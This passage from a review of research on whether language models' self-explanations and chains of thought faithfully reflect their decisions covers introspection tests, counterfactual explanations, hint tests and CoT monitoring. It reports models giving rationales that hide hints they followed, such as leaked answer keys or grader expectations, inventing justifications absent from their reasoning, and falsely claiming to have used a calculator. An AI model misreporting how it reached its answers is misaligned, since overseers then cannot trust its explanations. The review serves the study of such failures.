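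The regression can't separate the effects of speed and memory use if faster configurations always use more memory. Each weight also summarises many choices, so it doesn't explain any single one.

### Teaching a model random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this method to test whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report how much weight they gave each factor. They gave the models random preferences so that a plausible guess would be unlikely to match them.

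The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A program multiplied each attribute by its weight, added up the results and picked the option with the higher total.

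The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 examples in total. The examples included the options and the choices but never the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it had learned. These learned weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

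Next, in separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a decision and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't work out their weights from their earlier choices, because the prompt didn't include those choices. The researchers asked ten times for each decision-maker and averaged the replies.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models a second time, on examples of correct reports for 50 of the decision-makers, a step they call introspection training. They tested the models on the other 50, then repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped. The table shows how well the weights the models reported correlated with the weights estimated from their choices.

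| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, reports from the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after introspection training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before introspection training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after introspection training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

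The first two rows are the strongest evidence that the models could report something about their own decisions. The original models, which had only common sense to rely on, guessed the random weights very poorly, while the fine-tuned models did much better. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, so many individual reports must have been quite inaccurate. Estimating five weights from 50 choices also adds some error, which lowers the correlation even if the reports are right. The best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

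Introspection training brought the models close to that figure. Plunkett and colleagues deliberately used the assigned weights as the correct answers in this training, although the models had learned slightly different ones. They did so because the differences probably reflected common sense, and they didn't want to reward the models for reporting it. A model that recited the assigned weights perfectly would therefore have scored 0.84 or 0.87.

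The last two rows cover 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had no trained preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models made 100 choices for each, using whatever they already assumed about the character. The values rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training helped the models report preferences that did not come from fine-tuning.

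These rows are harder to interpret because the weights are no longer random. A model may use common sense about what Valjean would want both to make its choices and to guess its weights. The training could also have helped simply by teaching the models to use the scale correctly. For example, a model might first report 60 for an unwanted attribute to mean that it matters a lot, and later learn to report −60. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would show how accurate guesses based on common sense can be, but Plunkett and colleagues report no such comparison for the new decision-makers.

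### Access to the decision or knowledge of past behaviour?

Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning that taught the models to choose low ceilings may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's taste for low ceilings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider the study's controls against guessing strong, but they too say the reports may draw on stored knowledge about the model rather than on observation of a decision as it happens.

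*Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether models know things about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn. It defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from the training data alone. The test compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. They struggled when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story, and the training didn't help with related tasks.

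A model might predict its own behavior by working out its answer internally and reporting one feature of it. The prediction would then give information about what the model will do, but not why. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the most capable models have privileged access to their own policies (how they would act), even without special training. It also reports that this ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks, so a model's success at predicting its own quiz answers would be weak evidence about tuning.

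If a tuning model always weights accuracy and memory the same way, stored knowledge of those weights is good enough for an engineer. But the weights may change during a run. After three crashes, for instance, the model might give memory much more weight than usual. A stored description would still give the usual weights, so it would be wrong when the engineer most needed it.

The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues couldn't detect this problem, because each decision-maker's assigned weights stayed fixed. A version of the experiment for tuning could estimate the weights separately for histories with crashes and for those without, then check whether the stated weights change in the same way.

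### The smallest change that would alter a decision

A model can also explain a single decision by describing what would have changed it. For the earlier four-trial table, it might write, "I would have proposed a higher setting if the error at 0.8 had been below 0.41." Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual. This kind of explanation is easier to check with a counterfactual test than an ordinary reason, because the model has already specified how to change the input.

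A useful counterfactual must be valid, meaning that the decision changes, and should be minimal, meaning that no smaller change would have been enough. "If the error at 0.8 had been 0.01" is probably valid, but it gives little information about how low the error had to be for the model to decide differently. "If the error had been 0.57 instead of 0.58" is a tiny change that probably wouldn't affect the decision.

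In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models made both kinds of mistake. They tested seven models on three tasks with only two to four factors each. In one task, the model predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They collected the model's prediction for all 1,600 possible combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

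The study used Gower's distance to measure the size of a change. For numerical factors, this is the average change as a fraction of each factor's range. As an invented example, suppose a model puts a house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 square feet below the price limit, but would change its answer if the area were 5,000 square feet. The area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so this smallest change has a distance of (2,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.05. If the model instead suggests the largest possible house, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance is about 0.64. The excess distance is the difference between the two, about 0.59.

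Such suggestions were common. When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 always gave a valid one. But for 46 per cent of the houses it had to move above the limit, it proposed the largest house. Its average excess distance was 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of the counterfactuals were exactly minimal.

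The researchers then asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it. The models now changed too little, and average validity on the task of predicting income from age and education fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The share of exactly minimal counterfactuals rose to 14.9 per cent across all tasks, but no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these failures. When o3 had to pick the closest of four alternatives, it was right in all 1,000 trials. Unstable predictions don't explain them either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task. When the researchers reworded the prediction prompt in 50 ways, 91.4 per cent of the invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording.

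DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning text suggests another explanation. In 30 examples, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer to the altered question. It often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. When Mayne and colleagues told it to predict its own answers, validity on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and many of the predictions seemed wrong. The researchers suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for knowing what it would do in a separate conversation.

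They found no clear link between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did find one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged how one sentence related to another, and then edited the text to change their own answer. Each doubling in size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points.

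Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a larger model can succeed by understanding reviews better, without knowing anything about itself. The house-price limit differs from one model to another, so general knowledge of houses helps much less. Kalyvas and colleagues also had no way to find the smallest edit that would have worked, and measured only how close the edited text was to the original.

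Proposing a learning rate is more like the house-price task. The point at which a tuning model would switch from 0.4 to a higher rate depends on that model's own tendencies, so you can't work it out from general knowledge of neural networks.

Kalyvas and colleagues also compared ways of asking. One prompt had the model identify the key evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important. But they changed the model's answer less often, so they were less accurate as explanations of its decisions. Letting the model see its original answer in the same conversation gave the highest success rate in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

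By analogy, tuning prompts that require a hypothesis and a mechanism might make explanations more convincing to engineers without making them more faithful. However, an edit to a film review is very different from a tuning decision.

### Reports about changes inside the network

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether models have a more demanding introspective ability, that of reporting changes to their own activations. Activations are the numbers a network calculates internally as it processes text. Researchers can change them directly without changing the prompt, so they know what a correct report would be. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic started this line of work in 2025 by adding patterns that represent particular concepts to the activations of Claude models. The models sometimes reported that something unusual had happened, and occasionally named the concept.

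A tuning model can name the measurement that changed its choice without being able to report how much each factor influenced that choice. Failure to report this accurately would therefore be weak evidence against the model's stated reasons. An accurate report would be more informative if it came from a general ability to inspect internal processing, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

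In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight models with published weights and 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered a model's activations while it processed an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether anything in its computation had changed. In control runs he altered nothing. His score, AUROC, is the chance that an altered run gets a stronger report of change than an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing and always answering "yes" both score 0.5.

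The main result was 0.5007, which is essentially chance. It comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on just two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison across all eight models also showed no overall ability, but it used only 508 pairs, so it gives little evidence about any one model. Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, so its answers could hardly distinguish the two conditions. Its stated confidence did contain some information, because it tended to be lower when Ferrara had altered the activations (AUROC 0.647).

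The activations contained enough information to detect the change. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 per cent in Mistral. It made no errors on the 48 test cases in later layers. Ferrara then fine-tuned Qwen on 400 altered and 400 unaltered runs, and the fine-tuned model answered correctly on all 100 new alterations and all 100 control runs. He concludes that the original models have the information but lack a way to put it into words.

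*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* shows that this isn't true of every open model or every test. In it, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one it was. OLMo 3 32B, which had no special training for the task, answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. But the researchers used a very strong alteration in the network's first layer, a setting they had picked because it gave the best results. When they applied the same relative strength at layer 6, accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

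Their probe results also make Ferrara's results less surprising. Early in OLMo's training, a probe could find the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. A probe beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights (37.2 per cent). These alterations evidently leave traces that are easy to find, so Rubin and colleagues argue that a model could learn to report them without any broader access to its own computation.

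Singh and colleagues question what correct reports prove. In Lindsey's test, the activations were either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but the activations were left alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both detected altered activations in the original test, but they often reported altered activations in the new condition too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from altered activations.

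They also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model learned from examples to predict labels calculated from its own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the basic representations of the input words predicted those labels as well as the model did. The model could therefore have succeeded by learning which sentences tend to get which label, much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's review gave reasons an outsider could have guessed.

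Singh and colleagues say introspection also requires one part of the network to represent the state of another. They point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would be right about many alterations without any such representation. Ferrara's fine-tuned model may have learned a rule like this, and its perfect score doesn't show whether it did. Singh and colleagues want researchers to look for the mechanism itself, which is possible with language models because every activation can be recorded. They don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

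## Does the reasoning written before an answer show what produced the answer?

A chain of thought can influence a model's decision because the model writes it first, unlike a rationale written afterward. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the model writes "error rose between 0.4 and 0.8" before it proposes a value, that text becomes part of the input it uses to choose the value. Reasoning models, which have had extra training to reason at length, may write thousands of words before they answer.

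A chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer, because the model has access to the whole prompt when it writes that answer. A number or a hint in the prompt can affect the answer directly, regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning. Many researchers nevertheless read a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

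In a 2026 comparison of 12 open models, when a hint had apparently changed a model's answer, the written reasoning credited the hint in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. These rates depend heavily on what the researchers count as crediting the hint. The questions were also multiple-choice, so a model could follow a hint without working anything out. Written reasoning is probably more informative when the task takes several steps of calculation, as some tuning decisions do.

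### Hint tests and editing tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning includes the cue as a reason for the answer. This is a counterfactual test, like the word insertions of Atanasova and colleagues, but applied to reasoning written before the answer.

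In an editing test, researchers keep the question the same but cut the model's written reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake. If the final answer never changes, the model may not need the written reasoning to produce it.

A model can do well on a test of whether editing its reasoning changes its answer, yet do badly on a test of whether its reasoning mentions a hint it used. For example, the model may take a number from the hint and base a long written calculation on it without mentioning the source. If its answer depends on that calculation, editing the calculation would change the answer.

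Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, as the online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains. The feature changed the answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it. This rules out the simple account in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

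In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of Claude models and found that its effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in one family of models, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did. A larger model may depend less on its written reasoning because it can answer more of the questions without it, so low dependence doesn't show that the reasoning is misleading.

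Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the hint test to two reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

### Hints in twelve open models

Young repeated the Anthropic design with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted an answer as influenced if the model switched to the one in the hint.

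Five of the hints were sentences or tags added to the prompt. They influenced 10,276 of 29,880 answers, or about a third. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in each of these cases relied on the hint or only mentioned it.

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Influenced answers | Reasoning credits the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
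| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

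Some of the influenced answers may have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, since almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer. In those cases there was no influence for the reasoning to mention. The sixth hint, which only moved the hinted answer to the top of the list of options, gives a rough idea of how common such switches were. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If all of those were unrelated to the hint and the consistency hint had as many, they would make up 29 per cent of its 650 cases. The reasoning could then have mentioned the hint in as many as 50 per cent of the remaining consistency cases, which is still low. The same correction would barely change the figure for the unethical hint.

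### What counts as crediting a hint

The figures also depend on the scoring method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases with three methods. The first used a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same list, then passed every case without a match to a panel of three language models. The third used the Claude Sonnet 4 judge. The table shows the share of cases that each method counted as faithful, for five of the models and for all 12.

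| Model | Patterns only | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The scorers disagree most about the sycophancy hint, in which a professor suggests an answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then says that a careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The patterns match the mention of the professor, so they count the case as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful, because the model gives the analysis as its reason for the answer, not the professor's suggestion. On this hint, 883 cases were faithful according to the patterns and panel but unfaithful according to Claude Sonnet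 4, and two were the reverse.

Agreement between two scorers can look better than it is when both of them pass most cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the scorers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For the sycophancy hint, the patterns and panel passed 97.3 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 53.9 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 0.537. The scorers actually agreed on 56.5 per cent, which gives a kappa of only 0.06. For the grader hint, kappa was 0.42, which is moderate.

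Young regards both standards as defensible. The stricter one is closer to the definition of faithfulness, because the model changed its answer when the hint appeared, and a text that credits an independent analysis probably misdescribes that decision. A mention of the hint can still be enough for someone who only wants a warning that the prompt contained a suspicious one. But the stricter judge can also be more lenient than the patterns. It accepted an answer's fit with "the expected format" as a reference to the metadata tag, a reference the patterns had missed. No human labelled the cases, so each scorer's error rate is unknown.

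The choice of scorer also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when scored by the patterns and panel but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rises from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two scorers is only 0.67, although *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable.

Rates from different papers are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and either 74.8 or 94.8 per cent in Young's, depending on the scorer. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model itself may have changed between the two studies. A gap of 20 or 30 points between two papers may come entirely from such differences. Comparisons within one study are safer because every model is given the same hints and scored the same way. Small gaps still need checking with another scorer.

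### The thinking text and the final answer

Reasoning models produce a thinking text and then the answer that the user sees. In a third paper on the same experiment, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer.

| Where the words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
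| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Keywords associated with the hint therefore appeared far more often in the thinking text than in the answer. But many of the answers were a single letter, which is a reasonable reply to a multiple-choice question and contains no explanation that could be unfaithful. The keywords also included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint. The thinking texts were typically thousands of tokens long, so accidental matches were much more likely there.

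Individual cases give better evidence that a final answer can misrepresent the thinking. On a medical question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its thinking text that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The model then followed the hint and chose D, that these patients are less likely to have mineral deposits on a urinary catheter. In its final answer, it justified D by writing that diabetes makes urine more dilute, which reduces the minerals, an argument that appears nowhere in the thinking text.

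When a reasoning model tunes a system, the rationale in its log is usually part of the final answer. The model may have written that rationale after it had already chosen a value in the thinking text, which would make it an after-the-fact explanation even if it appears above the proposed value in the log. Someone auditing a tuning run should therefore keep the thinking text too, if the developer makes it available.

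### Where the model finds the cue

In most hint tests, the cue is a plain statement in the user's message. A tuning agent usually gets its measurements as the output of a tool, and it has to infer what a list of numbers implies.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested both differences on 15 open models, using signs of the user's preferences as cues. In one scenario, a county board must vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model may slant its answer towards the user's politics. The cue appeared with identical wording in either the user's message or a tool's output. It either stated the preference in a summary or gave raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

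The researchers counted how often the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer. Merely mentioning the user's views did not count. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models stated this intention less often when the cue came from tool output than when it came from a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated it less often when the cue was raw material. Each of the 11 models tested on reading the raw material identified the correct preference more than 80 per cent of the time.

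A low rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore also report how often, among all answers with a cue, the model follows the preference without saying so:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that say so)

As an invented example, if half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning states this in 60 per cent of those, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, of all answers follow the cue without the reasoning stating it. In the experiment, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool output than for user messages.

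The researchers also told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap in unstated adoption between tool output and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated adoption rose for user messages, so the instruction made their reasoning about those messages less complete.

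These results also depend on an automatic judge. A second judge gave every model a higher rate of stated intentions, but the main differences remained. The cause of those differences is less clear. A tool result comes with a record of the call that requested it, which the researchers had written for the model. Models may also describe information from tools and information from users differently.

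### Changing the reasoning partway through

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine open models and changed it at one of five points between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through. They removed everything after the change and had the model continue from there eight times. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

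The researchers used seven kinds of edit, most of which changed one step. They replaced a step with text from Wikipedia, filled it with random characters, added a false fact or a wrong step, or switched to an unrelated topic. In the two milder edits, another model wrote the next step correctly or reworded all the reasoning so far without changing its meaning.

The models recovered from nearly all of these. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99 per cent accuracy even after five separate wrong steps.

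The model responded to the false claim and corrected it, so it used the text even though its answer didn't change. A simple editing test would suggest the opposite, because it treats an unchanged answer as evidence that the model didn't use the text. Other results also show that the written text affects what follows. After the reasoning was switched to an unrelated topic 10 per cent of the way through, adding the word "Wait" raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points, averaged over the models.

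Rewording did the most consistent damage, although the researchers compared 100 of the reworded texts with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same. Normally about 15 per cent of the model's sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, but only 7.6 per cent of those it wrote after the rewording did. Von Recum and colleagues think that the rewording removed phrases that prompt a model to check its work. If so, the text's style helps to produce the answer, and a reader who follows only the argument would miss that influence.

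The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved. On harder problems, a model might be less able to replace a damaged step, and its answer might depend more on the written reasoning. The study measures recovery from errors and doesn't measure how often the written reasoning is faithful.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examine the links between steps instead of damaging them. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it. They then measure how much the model's prediction of that step depends on those supporting steps and how much more it depends on the rest of the earlier reasoning. If *D*₂ is the total dependence on supporting steps and *D*₁ is the additional dependence on everything else, the unfaithful share is

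*D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

If a conclusion cites only step 3, but the model's prediction of that conclusion also changes a lot when step 1 changes, the extra dependence counts towards *D*₁. On mathematical and other multi-step questions, this kind of unfaithfulness was consistently higher when the model was less certain, but it had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was right. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was faithful.

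This measure would miss most of the problems in a hint test. It keeps the whole prompt available at every step and counts only dependence on earlier reasoning, so an unmentioned hint in the prompt doesn't raise the score. An unmentioned measurement in a tuning prompt wouldn't raise it either.

### When a task can't be done without written reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says its experiments suggest that a chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but disagrees with people who conclude that chains of thought are useless for monitoring.

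METR recommends thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember intermediate results and plan. A scratchpad needs to contain the steps that the model can do only by writing them down, but it doesn't need to list everything that influenced the answer.

A comment under the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, about Anthropic's paper, explains why hint tests may make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. A model can copy an answer from a hint in a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. If a task needs many steps that each depend on the one before, the model has to write some of them down, where a reader can see them.

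Gema and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their results, because slanting an answer towards a known preference may not take several steps of reasoning. They also tested how much the reasoning helps an observer. A language model read each transcript and rated how far the answer had been tailored to the user. When it saw both the reasoning and the final answer, its ratings scored between 0.71 and 0.73 for accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the score when the cue was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the cue was in tool output. A weaker observer gained slightly more from the reasoning, and did so in both cases.

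The two positions are compatible. The written reasoning adds little when the model can answer without it, and METR's argument is about tasks where the model needs it. The argument's weak point is that readers often can't tell which kind of task they have. A long chain of thought isn't a reliable sign that the model needed it, because a model can write a long justification for an answer it could have given immediately.

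### From hints to measurements

None of these experiments involved tuning a numerical setting, so their rates shouldn't be applied directly to tuning. These tests usually use hints that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a leaked answer key, whereas a measurement should affect a tuning decision, and many prompts ask the model to cite one. The more likely fault in tuning is therefore the opposite one, where the model cites a measurement that had no effect on its choice. A standard hint test can't detect this because it examines only cases where the hint changed the answer. The tuning-rationale protocol described earlier can, because it also counts cases where the choice stays the same.

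Models may also leave out measurements that did influence their answers. Young, Cornish and Rogers (2025) found that on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but reported fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A measurement is a helpful cue, and it usually arrives as raw tool output. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, models were also less likely to state the influence of information that arrived in this form. But that experiment was about preferences, which a model may treat very differently from test scores.

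The form of the answer also affects how easily researchers can tell what produced it. When a model switches to the hinted option on a multiple-choice question, the hint probably caused the switch. A proposed learning rate can change slightly, and several measurements can each account for part of the change, so the tuning protocol repeats its prompts 20 times.

Whether METR's argument applies depends on the decision. A model can halve a learning rate after a crash without writing anything out, so its written reasoning could easily omit or invent the cause of that decision. Fitting a curve to several trials takes some arithmetic, which most models would have to write out. For example, the parabola fitted earlier to the invented table, 0.41 − 0.02*u* + 0.19*u*² with *u* in doublings from 0.4, has its lowest point at a setting of about 0.41.

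Suppose a model writes this equation in its chain of thought and then proposes 0.41. A tester could change 0.02 to 0.12 in the written equation and let the model continue. The lowest point of the altered curve is at *u* ≈ 0.32, which corresponds to a setting of about 0.50. If the model now proposes 0.50, it is using the equation. If it still proposes 0.41 without mentioning the change, the equation probably had little effect on the choice. The model might also detect the error and recalculate, as in the experiments of von Recum and colleagues. That would show that it uses what it has written, but not whether the original equation had produced the original proposal.

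## Why do models give unsupported justifications, and what reduces them?

A model may produce an answer and its explanation by separate computations. Researchers tracing a model's inner workings found evidence of this when it did simple addition. Models also learn to explain themselves from people's written explanations of their own thinking, and much of their later training rewards correct answers without checking the reasons.

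The most successful remedy so far is to train a model to write reasoning that lets an observer predict its behaviour. This works well for one kind of influence on the answer and poorly for others. Changing the prompt has helped much less.

### Deciding and explaining separately

The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activations into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They mapped which features affect which others.

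The model runs two calculations in parallel to add 36 and 59. One is approximate, and uses features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, because the model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. The explanation is correct arithmetic and partly matches what the model did, which included combining the 6 with the 9, but nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying a 1.

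To check that the last-digit feature affects the output, the researchers used a prompt in which it helps predict the year in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They acknowledge that their maps capture only part of what the network does, so a carrying step could exist in a part they didn't see. Other models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and propose that the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix.

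Separate computations can still produce a true explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the tracing suggests that it guessed. In another run, a person suggested an answer, and the model chose its intermediate steps to reach it.

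Three examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest a limit to METR's argument that written reasoning is informative when a task requires it. If a model can't do the task even by writing out the steps, it may invent them. A tuning model could easily be unable to fit a curve to 12 interacting settings, even in writing.

### Imitating human explanations

Separate computations explain how a false explanation can arise, but not why this one described carrying. The Anthropic researchers suggest that a model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying, but learns to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers are right. The claim about the calculator fits this account even better, because it can't have come from the model observing its own processing.

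This is the researchers' interpretation, and they didn't test it separately. One test would be to train two copies of a model on texts that explain addition differently. If imitation is the cause, the copies should give different explanations but add the same way.

Imitation can't be the full explanation, because the models that Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned could partly report randomly assigned preferences, which no human text describes. Imitation probably matters most when there is a standard reason to give, as there is for almost any change to a learning rate. It may also explain some claims that the data don't support. The solver-tuning agent wrote about restarts and time spent on heuristics, though its log recorded neither. This is the sort of diagnosis an expert would give with a fuller log.

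### Training that doesn't check the reasons

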